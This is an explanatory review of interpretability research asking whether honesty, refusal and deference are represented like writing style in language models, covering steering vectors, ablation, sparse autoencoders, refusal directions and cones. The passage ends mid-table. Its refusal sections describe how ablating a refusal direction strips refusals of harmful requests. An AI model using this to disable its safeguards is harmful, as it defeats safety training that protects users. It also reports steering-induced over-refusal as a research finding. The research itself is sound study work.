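# Are honesty, refusal and deference represented like writing style inside language models?

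## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, which has a writing style, such as formal or chatty, and what looks like a set of values. For example, it may tell the truth, decline a dangerous request, or side with whatever the user already believes. Researchers can change both kinds of trait by altering the numbers a model computes while it writes, and much the same arithmetic works on both. This raises the question of whether a model uses the same kind of mechanism to encode both.

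Suppose a user asks whether herbal tea will cure a bacterial infection. An assistant could answer honestly in a formal style, saying that no good evidence supports herbal tea as a treatment and that the user should see a physician. It could give the same honest answer casually: "Nope, tea won't fix that, go see a doctor." It could lie in a formal style, saying that herbal tea is an established treatment for bacterial infection. Or it could refuse, saying that it cannot give medical advice. The two honest answers make the same claim in almost entirely different words. The lie has the same style as the formal honest answer, and the two could differ by only the word "not".

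Formality and poetic diction are stylistic traits, ways of writing that can change while the content stays the same. Honesty, refusal and deference are alignment-relevant traits because they bear on whether a model acts safely and truthfully. Deference is the tendency to go along with the user's stated opinion, and it would matter in the tea example if the user had announced a firm belief in tea.

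There are two simple answers to the question. The first is that a value such as honesty is one more direction inside the model, like formality, and training adjusts the model along both. The second is that a value is a different kind of thing, because lying and refusing depend on an earlier computation about what is true or what the user is asking for, while tone does not. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, since anyone with the hardware can read and change their internal numbers.

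### What a model computes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation. Since a list of numbers is a point in space, they can describe activations geometrically.

Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: at a given token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings in a blend of what their activations hold. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, transforming what is there and often supplying stored facts. Neither part replaces the activation. Each computes an update and adds it:

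activation after layer ℓ = activation before layer ℓ + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, stresses that this additive structure lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. For the same reason, a vector added at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it.

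Chat models also receive a few tokens from a fixed template that surrounds the user's request and marks where the request ends and the reply should begin. These tokens carry no content of their own, but the ones after the request are the last the model processes before its first word, so researchers often look there for signs of how it will respond.

Most of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

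*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for models of this type, but grants that straight lines approximate many features well enough to be useful. The weak version is hard to refute, so we can infer little from it about any given trait. For example, a direction for movie-review sentiment is not evidence that honesty has one.

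Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how it is defined. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers used "my stone" and "your stone" as the labels instead, accuracy reached 99%. A finding that honesty is or isn't linear therefore applies only to the model, layer, dataset and definition of honesty that were tested.

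### Finding a direction and using it

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects examples with the trait and examples without it, records the activations at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch et al., 2024) used this subtraction to study writing style in Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model whose activations are 4,096 numbers long. Among other contrasts, it compared Shakespearean sentences with modern translations. A few months later, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applied the same subtraction to harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction that controls refusal.

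Steering means adding the direction back while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the trait. Konen and colleagues found that steering too strongly sometimes produces nonsense, so every steering result holds only over some range of α.

Ablation does the reverse and removes whatever the activation has along the direction. For a direction r of length one,

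h′ = h − (h·r)r

where h·r, the dot product, comes from multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. (Researchers also ablate whole components, such as an attention head, for the same reason.)

The same recipe works for Shakespeare and for refusal. This is the best quick argument for the first simple answer, but it is weaker than it looks because subtracting two averages returns some direction whatever the two sets contain. Barez and colleagues also warn that a vector may steer successfully through pathways that have little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour. Quite different vectors can also have the same effect. A working direction for each trait was therefore always likely, and the more informative evidence is how those directions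 behave.

Studies also often use probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. A good probe shows that the information is present at that layer but not that the model uses it, so careful studies follow a probe with steering or ablation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. With an SAE, nobody has to choose a contrast in advance, but a person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for, and the features may not match the units the original model computes with.

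To compare two directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u||v|)

It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

### A worked example in three dimensions

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only three numbers. Two formal texts give the activations (3, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 3), which average to (3, 3, 2). Two casual texts give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which average to (1, 1, 1). The formality direction is the formal average minus the casual average, (2, 2, 1).

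Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (0, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4), which average (1, 3, 3). Two harmless requests produce (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1), which average (2, 1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives the refusal direction, (−1, 2, 2).

Both directions have length 3, and their dot product is −2 + 4 + 2 = 4, so their cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44. Now we steer the average harmless request, (2, 1, 1), towards formality with α = 1. We measure how formal or how refusal-like an activation is by scaling the matching direction to length one and taking its dot product with the activation.

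| Step | Activation | Formality reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, unsteered | (2, 1, 1) | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| After adding the formality direction | (4, 3, 2) | 5.33 | 2.00 |
| After then ablating the refusal direction | (4.67, 1.67, 0.67) | 4.44 | 0 |

Formality rose by 3, but refusal also rose by 1.33, an unintended change. The ratio of the refusal change to the formality change equals the cosine between the two vectors. The average harmful request has a refusal value of 3.67. If the model refuses anything past the halfway point of 2.17, steering for formality at α = 1 leaves a harmless question just below that threshold, so the model still answers it, but at α = 1.2 the model refuses. Ablating refusal prevents this but also removes some formality. A researcher could instead remove the refusal component from the formality vector before steering. The resulting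 vector raises formality by 2.41 and leaves refusal unchanged.

Real models are less obliging. The later layers are not linear, so perpendicular directions at one layer don't guarantee independent behaviour at the output.

A cosine also needs a baseline, because the value expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, two random directions have an average cosine of 0.5, ignoring sign, so 0.44 would not suggest a connection. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the chance level at 0.012 for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. But at the template token just before the reply, that model's activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and the cosine between unrelated directions can reach 0.41. The model's refusal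 direction and its direction for moral judgment had a cosine of 0.10 at that token. This is well above 0.012, but the correct baseline is 0.41, so it does not indicate a relation. Low cosines need a baseline too. Lee and colleagues note that findings of perpendicular concepts became less persuasive once others pointed out that random concepts are also perpendicular.

### Trigger and manner

The toy geometry leaves out a difference between formality and refusal. A model can use a formal tone in every sentence, but one that refused every request would be useless, so it has to detect something that calls for refusal before it refuses. The trigger is what a behaviour depends on, such as a harmful request. The manner is how the response is worded, such as the apology and the "I can't help with that". For deference, the trigger is the user's opinion and the manner is agreement. Honesty doesn't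 fit this distinction as well. The closest thing to a trigger is whatever the model has encoded about what is true, and a lie departs from that but may be worded in an ordinary way.

Steering adds the same vector αv whatever the request, so it can produce a behaviour even when the usual trigger is missing. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, a Google chat model, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. It is unclear from this reply whether the vector gave the model a refusing manner or made it wrongly treat the request as harmful.

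In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The team then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is the stronger evidence, because a vector that only promoted refusing words would have pushed the answer towards "No". For the same reason, the refusal result could partly reflect the wording of the test.

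Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Harm can be read from the middle layers, along a direction that the languages largely share. The change that accompanies refusal grows towards the last layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. When they added the harm direction at every generation step, 65% of the harmful requests that the model had been answering became refusals, compared with 4% of benign ones. Because the push was constant, this selective effect would be expected if refusal has a threshold and the harmful requests were already close to it. The evidence for the generation-time part of this account comes from one model.

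The distinction between trigger and manner does not exactly match the one between value and style, however. Linguists have long held that register responds to circumstances. Biber and Conrad observe in *Register, Genre, and Style* that "Ok, see ya later" is a natural end to a conversation but almost inconceivable as the end of a textbook. They reserve "style" for features that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, and treat register features as adapted to situation and purpose. By that definition, Shakespearean diction is a purer example of style than formality is.

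Chat models adapt their wording considerably to the messages they receive. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely a reply is to contain a given kind of word when the message before it did, using real conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4). In English, this increase averaged 0.068 for function words, such as pronouns and articles, when ChatGPT answered users and 0.035 when users answered ChatGPT. For common nouns with a synonym, where the speaker had a choice of word, the figures were 0.442 and 0.141. So the preceding message can trigger changes in style too, and it affected ChatGPT's wording more than its users'.

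A model can refuse a request even when there is no harm to detect. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, told Qwen2.5-3B to decline everything. It then declined to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion, in much the same tone it uses to turn down a request for text that bullies a child. The refusal was triggered by a plain instruction rather than by the content of the request. The remaining contrast with style is probably one of degree, since the cues for style are often explicit in the user's words, while a model has to infer harm or falsehood from meaning.

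### Four measures

Four measurements make the question testable. Each should compare a value, such as honesty, with a range of styles, because styles such as formality and poetic diction may also differ from one another. A value looks like a different kind of thing only if it falls outside the range that styles cover.

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably induces and suppresses it. Control should improve or hold steady with each added direction up to that number, then level off. They score control as the share of replies that show the intended change and remain coherent. It would be evidence of similarity if control of honesty and formality both levelled off at one direction under the same test, and evidence of difference if formality levelled off at one while honesty was still improving at five. The test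 has to include ablation, so studies that only add a vector don't establish a trait's dimensionality.

Location refers to which layers and attention heads carry a trait. Shared heads, or the same band of layers, would be evidence that a value is represented like style, while separate heads, or a processing stage not used for style, would be evidence against it. Refusal has a detecting stage and a writing stage, so comparing it with formality can support either view, depending on which stage the researcher measured. Barez and colleagues add that models often carry the same information redundantly, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

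To test steerability, the researcher measures how strongly and predictably behaviour changes with α, and on what share of prompts, before the text becomes incoherent. If values and styles both respond smoothly over similar ranges of α, that would be evidence that they are represented similarly. A value that jumps at a threshold, or moves the right way on some prompts and the wrong way on others, would be evidence of a difference, provided styles did not do the same under the same test. Style steering can fail too. Konen and colleagues saw no notable shift in sentiment on questions like who painted the Mona Lisa, which leave little room for expression, so it would be unfair to hold value vectors to a higher standard.

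Entanglement is unintended change in one trait when another is altered, such as the 1.33-unit change in refusal in the worked example. It is the hardest of the four to interpret. If making a model casual also makes it refuse less, the two traits share some machinery, which favours similarity. If steering style leaves values alone, either answer could still be right, because two traits can be separate and still be represented in the same way. Unequal effects would be stronger evidence. If steering honesty disturbed a dozen other behaviours while steering formality disturbed almost none, that would be hard to reconcile with a value being just another direction. Any such comparison needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction has some effect. In Sarvam-30B, a random vector as long as the harm vector made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered.

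## How register, formality and poetic style are represented

To judge whether honesty or refusal is represented like a style, we need to know how a style is represented. Researchers have found that adding one vector can make a model more formal or more casual. They have also found that very different vectors can push a model towards the same style, and that informality activates many separate features, so a style may not be represented by a single vector.

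### Building a style vector

Konen and colleagues compared two ways of building a style vector in Alpaca-7B. The older method searches for a vector that makes the model write a given sentence from an empty prompt, does this for many sentences, and averages the results. The newer method records activations while the model reads and computes the difference in means. For the Shakespeare dataset, the search took about 150 hours and produced 491 usable vectors per layer. Recording took at most 8 hours per dataset, covered every sentence, and gave vectors that steered the model more strongly. Most later work also starts from recorded activations.

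A vector built this way contains every difference between the two sets of text, including differences in subject matter. Konen and colleagues took their positive-sentiment vector from restaurant reviews. When they applied it to a question about a typical family's day in 1980, the answer became an account of a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner.

Later studies try to hold the content fixed. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) trained small add-on sets of weights that shift a model towards formal or informal writing. They ran the same inputs through the model with and without the add-on and recorded the difference in activations, which cancels out most of the inputs' content. Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4.1 scoring formality out of 10, a single vector produced text that averaged 8.61 in one direction and 2.22 in the other, and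 formality rose roughly in line with the strength with which the vector was applied. This is good evidence that one vector is enough to move formality both ways, at least as scored by a judge model.

### What human readers notice

Until recently, almost all evidence on style vectors came from automatic classifiers. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, ran what they describe as the first human evaluation. They tested emotional tone rather than formality, so their results apply to register only by analogy. They used an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B and derived their vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion.

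The team recruited 227 people and kept 190, excluding those who failed a test of recognising emotion in text or who finished suspiciously fast. Each person read replies to one of 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review. The replies were steered toward six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Readers scored each reply from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for comprehensibility.

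Readers noticed the steering for five of the six emotions. Between the lowest and highest strengths, average ratings rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Ratings for anger and sadness rose less, to 3.10 and 3.54. Joy peaked at 4.63 and then fell. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18, although the dataset had about seven times as many examples of surprise as of fear. If steering also failed for honesty, that alone wouldn't show that honesty is represented differently from style.

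The useful range of strengths was narrow. Comprehensibility held steady up to a strength of about 0.15 and then declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. The highest ratings for disgust and fear therefore came from text that was harder to follow. The threshold depends on the set-up, because the team added vectors at every layer and a given strength has less effect when they are added at fewer layers.

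Human readers also noticed side effects that the classifier missed. When the team steered towards anger, people saw more disgust and sadness too, while the classifier's scores for non-target emotions mostly stayed flat or fell. Readers and the classifier agreed fairly well on the target emotion, with an average correlation of 0.78 across the six emotions. Automatic scores are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a style vector works, but they are poor at detecting its side effects.

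### Features for informal register

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show whether a style has several parts because it has separate features, whereas a difference in means always returns one vector. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied slang in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, to find out whether it has a general representation of informality or a separate one for each language. They used SAEs with 131,072 features each.

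They chose words with both a slang and a literal meaning to avoid the simplest confound, which is that slang uses different words. For example, "fire" appears in "That movie was straight fire" and in a sentence about a fire in London 300 years ago. The dataset has 8,621 such examples, covering 130 words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian.

For each feature, they computed how much more often it was active on the slang uses:

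Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

One feature at layer 20, for example, was active on 59.9% of English slang tokens and 7.8% of literal ones. It was also active more often on slang than on literal tokens in Hebrew (24.0% against 2.8%) and Russian (28.8% against 1.3%).

The team listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language and looked for overlap. At layer 20, ten features appeared on all three lists, 30 on exactly two and 210 on only one. At layer 9, nine features were on all three. To see how much overlap chance would produce, they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, which gave an average of 0.74 shared features and a maximum of 7. So Gemma has a core of informality features shared by all three languages, but most of the features that respond to slang are specific to one language.

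No single feature detects slang reliably. When the best all-round feature was active, it was right 96.6% of the time, but it picked up only 24% of slang tokens. The ten "shared core" features are also only weakly similar to one another. Their directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.152, which is 7.8 times their similarity to randomly chosen features but still close to perpendicular.

To test whether the features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten layer-20 features into one vector. They added it at six strengths while the model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages. The features had come from only three of these languages, not from the other six (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic). GPT-4o-mini then rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

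In all nine languages, formality fell as the push increased, with correlations between −0.33 in Georgian and −0.51 in Japanese. Across the six new languages, average formality dropped from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, and most of that change came from pushing towards informality. About 90% of completions stayed in the language of the prompt, and most of the rest switched to English. The model also used local slang instead of translating English expressions. For example, Russian completions about the film used the word for "bomb", which means something like "a blast".

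A control with random features supports the result. The shared features gave correlations of −0.79 in English and −0.74 in German over a somewhat wider range of strengths, while vectors made from ten random features gave almost none (0.006 and −0.06). GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings are weaker evidence outside English and German. They correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked them in the other five languages.

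It is less certain what the shared features represent, because slang and literal uses of a word differ in meaning and mood as well as register. Calling a film "fire" is praise, for example, so some of the features may track enthusiasm. Kialy and colleagues accept this, and argue that register can't be fully separated from meaning because speakers express register partly through their choice of meaning. The study also covers only one model.

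In a stricter test, the team steered Gemma in each source language with features that ranked highly for the other two languages but were not on that language's own list. These features also controlled formality, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77 at layer 20, so the shared core is one of several sets of features that can make Gemma more casual.

### How many dimensions a style needs

Kialy and colleagues controlled informality with a single vector, so the ten features don't mean that it needs ten dimensions. Steering a style can take far fewer directions than the number of features that respond to it.

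An author's overall style seems more likely than formality to need several directions. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) split style into aspects drawn from rhetoric and composition. They had a language model paraphrase a sample of an author's writing with one aspect reversed, for instance by making figurative wording literal. The difference between the two texts' activations in Llama-3.2-3B gave a direction for that aspect.

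The table below covers six aspects. The first column of figures gives the share of rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most, according to GPT-4.1. The second gives how closely steering with that aspect alone matched the author's style, as measured by a separate model that compares writing styles.

| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Style match |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% | 0.310 |
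| Tone | 93.5% | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 0.463 |
| Structure | 25.5% | 0.399 |

Except for tone, the vectors for the aspects that were hardest to isolate steered best. One likely reason is that these vectors carry several aspects at once. For example, it is hard to change a text's structure without also changing its sentences and words. Combining the vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure raised the match to 0.485, only slightly higher than with the figurative language vector alone.

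The six directions all point broadly the same way. After Tran and colleagues removed the shared component, 60% of the pairs had negative cosines, which the team interprets as conflict between aspects. The removal itself accounts for part of this result, because the remaining vectors roughly cancel out, so some pairs have to point in opposing directions.

Tran and colleagues' steering tests are more convincing. At a fixed strength, the shared component alone gave a style match of 0.267. Adding the distinctive parts of each aspect raised it to 0.339, and adding them in reverse cut it to 0.153. The distinctive parts therefore carry information about the author's style. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component could reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases, so it may be partly an artefact.

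But they summed everything into one vector before steering, so the experiment shows that some directions suit an author better than others. It doesn't show that control requires more than one direction. In a separate test on formality alone, splitting style into aspects gave a smaller advantage over a purpose-trained rewriting model, which fits the idea that formality is simpler than authorship.

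*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) derives the dimensions from the model's own replies instead. The researchers sampled 30 replies to the same prompt, averaged the activations over each reply, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then steered the model both ways along each of the top two directions and had another model name the difference in one word. The names included "formality" and "sarcasm".

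To check these names, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched a listed control, under a fairly loose rule that counts "snarkiness" as a match for "sarcasm". The same analysis of the replies' text, without the activations, gave 38.4%. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the figure for activations was 35.3%, because its replies differed mainly in formatting and structure. Style is therefore not always among the largest sources of variation in a model's activations.

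These results don't show how many dimensions style has either. Mallavarapu and Gu chose to keep two directions per prompt, while people asked for 3.9 controls on average. Their method always returns perpendicular directions, so we can't use it to determine whether formality and sarcasm are independent in the model.

Wang, Yao and Chen come closest to counting the directions that represent formality. They kept eight principal components when removing noise from their data, and report that eight were enough to capture the core variation in style. They then reduced these to one vector, so the eight components don't measure how many directions are needed to control formality.

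Wang and colleagues tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They found that one direction can control refusals of harmful requests, but even five don't fully control refusal in general contexts. Nobody appears to have published the same test for formality. *Causal-Steer* uses a single vector to make text more or less formal, but it doesn't test whether a second direction would improve control, or whether removing the direction would stop the model from writing formally.

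Any comparison of dimensionality between refusal and style therefore lacks a matched control. Finding ten features for slang and one direction for refusal doesn't show that style is more complex, because the ten features are those that respond to slang, while the one direction is what is needed to steer refusal.

### Is there one direction for a style?

Formality and refusal may each have more than one direction, although researchers often speak of "the" formality direction or "the" refusal direction. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think so in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They tried to make Qwen3-4B write abstracts for AI papers in the style of a particular researcher, given three of that researcher's earlier abstracts.

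They built one vector by hand for each author. They had the model write a plain abstract for each of the three earlier papers, then subtracted its activations from those of the author's real abstract. Since both abstracts describe the same paper, the subtraction removes most of the subject matter. They also trained a separate network to predict a vector from the three abstracts. They trained it to produce vectors that made the model more likely to write what the author had actually written, and did not train it to copy the handmade vector.

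The handmade and learned vectors were almost perpendicular. At layers 18, 19 and 20, their average cosines were −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04, about what two unrelated vectors would give in 2,560 dimensions. The handmade vectors also concentrated their effect in a few dimensions, while the learned ones spread it over nearly all of them.

The handmade and learned vectors nevertheless steered about equally well. Popp and colleagues scored style with a classifier that predicts which of the 203 authors wrote an abstract. It was right for 34.5% of abstracts with the handmade vector and 35.0% with the learned one, a difference of one abstract. On 328 new authors, the figures were 26.2% and 28.4%. To score quality, they had a judge model compare each output with the author's real abstract. It picked the steered output 94.3% of the time with the handmade vector and 89.6% with the learned one. When they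 applied the learned vector only to layers 18 to 20, as they had with the handmade one, that rate rose to 97.5% and the classifier's accuracy was 34.0%.

However, neither vector had much effect. With steering, the classifier was right for only seven or eight more abstracts out of 203. It was already right for 31.0% of abstracts written with no information about the author, because each author tends to write about the same topics, and it reached only 53.2% on the authors' real abstracts. Popp and colleagues didn't check whether a vector made for one author works as well for another, so both vectors may make the text sound more human, with little that is specific to the author. An average cosine near zero could also hide positive values for some authors and negative values for others.

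Even so, two unrelated directions had similar effects on the same task, which is consistent with different sets of slang features working in Gemma. It makes more sense to describe a direction as one way to produce a style than as the style itself. Later layers transform whatever a researcher adds, so adding different directions can lead to similar text.

This also limits what we can learn from comparing directions across traits. Finding that a model's honesty vector is perpendicular to its formality vector wouldn't show that it represents the two differently, because two vectors for one author's style can also be perpendicular. Refusal looks like style in this respect, since Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that control refusals of harmful requests about equally well.

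### Poetic style

There is much less evidence on poetic style than on formality. The Shakespearean vector is the best-known example of steering towards a literary style, but Konen and colleagues give only one sample answer and no score for it. When asked to define happiness, the steered model described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". This is archaic religious prose with no metre or rhyme, which suggests that the vector captured old-fashioned diction and perhaps some of the associated subject matter.

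Figurative language has better support. It gave the best style match of any single aspect in Tran and colleagues' tests. But those tests used Reddit posts, and in about half of the rewrites the biggest change was to something other than figurative language. Much of the effect of a vector labeled "figurative language" may therefore come from tone or sentence structure.

Rhyme seems to work differently from register and formality. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

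So the model chose a word in advance and wrote the line to lead up to it. Adding the same style vector at every token could make a whole poem sound more archaic, but it is not obvious how that would produce a rhyme that suits the previous line. Metre poses a similar problem, because whether a syllable should be stressed depends on its place in the line. Poetic diction may well behave like formality, but verse form probably needs a mechanism that tracks what the model has already written.

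## How refusal is represented

Researchers have tested refusal more thoroughly than formality, using ablation as well as steering. Steering along one direction is enough to make a model refuse almost anything. However, many directions have this effect, and removing one of them doesn't stop every kind of refusal. Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and formality has no obvious counterpart to this representation of harmfulness.

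### The single refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues made the idea of a refusal direction prominent with two causal tests. First, they removed the direction while each of 13 chat models answered 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused, and refusals fell. Then they added the direction while the models answered 100 ordinary requests, and the models began to refuse those. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models came from five families, whose developers had used two different kinds of safety training, so the result is not specific to one kind.

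Both words need some qualification, because adding the direction can produce refusals even if the model doesn't normally use it to refuse, and the removal test covered only harmful requests.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 languages and found that a refusal direction from one language affects refusal in the others. The direction therefore isn't tied to the wording of English refusals either. Informality features in Gemma also worked across languages, so transfer across languages doesn't set refusal apart from style.

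### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other refusal directions by optimising a vector. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these conditions. The regions are cones. A cone with perpendicular basis directions b₁ to bₙ contains every non-zero combination

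r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0

With two basis directions at right angles, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would reduce refusal.

The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models it tested. It checked each cone by sampling 256 directions inside the cone. As the dimensions increased, more sampled directions had little effect, especially in the smaller Qwen models. One plausible reason is that larger models have longer activations (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which leaves room for more distinct directions.

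A five-dimensional cone is compatible with a steering dimensionality of one, because the cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that each work alone, while steering dimensionality is the number of directions needed together for reliable control.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, later layers expressed the other less strongly. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer ℓ,

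cos(xℓ, u) = cos(xℓ without v, u) and cos(xℓ, v) = cos(xℓ without u, v)

Here xℓ is the activation at that layer, and "without v" means the researchers ablated v throughout the model. In other words, removing either direction leaves the other as strongly expressed as before.

The team trained several directions to meet this condition as closely as possible. Each still affected refusal more than a random vector did, though the effect shrank with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one. The results fit a decision that adds up several contributions better than one in which the directions are backups for one another, since removing a single backup should have changed little. But the team optimised every direction towards the same target replies, and optimisation may find ways of producing refusal that the model seldom uses.

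An author's style also had more than one working direction, so this is not special to refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that the model can't fulfil, either because it lacks the ability or because the user treats it as a person with a body and a past. Two more cover incomplete questions and questions with no definite answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models sometimes refuse by mistake.

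The team computed a direction for each category as a difference in means. It reports comparisons between these directions only for Gemma, where their pairwise cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and mistaken refusals, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The safety directions formed one cluster, and the directions for missing abilities and missing information formed another. Fresh prompts from the same category gave directions with average cosines of about 0.97 or more, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences between categories.

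How closely the categories are related is less clear. The team read Gemma's activations at the template token just before the reply, and at that token in OLMo-3-7B, even unrelated directions can reach a cosine similarity of 0.41. Ten of the 11 directions also used the same pool of benign prompts, which raises their cosine similarities. Steering is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than cosine similarity is.

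For the steering test, Joad and colleagues used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group right. Steering Gemma strongly along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was nearly the same whichever direction the team added.

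Part of this agreement comes from steering so strongly that the model refuses almost everything, which makes all directions look alike. At a moderate strength, Gemma's over-refusal ranged from 38% for three of the non-safety directions to 82% for professional advice, while it still refused 91% to 99% of the prompts it should refuse. The curves have similar shapes but rise faster with steering strength for the safety directions. This supports a shared control for refusal but doesn't show that the directions are interchangeable.

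Removing a safety direction had more varied effects. It reduced refusals to near zero in most safety categories, but the models still refused many requests in the non-safety categories. The table shows the share of requests that each model still refused.

| Non-safety category | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Request is incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
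| Question has no determinate answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
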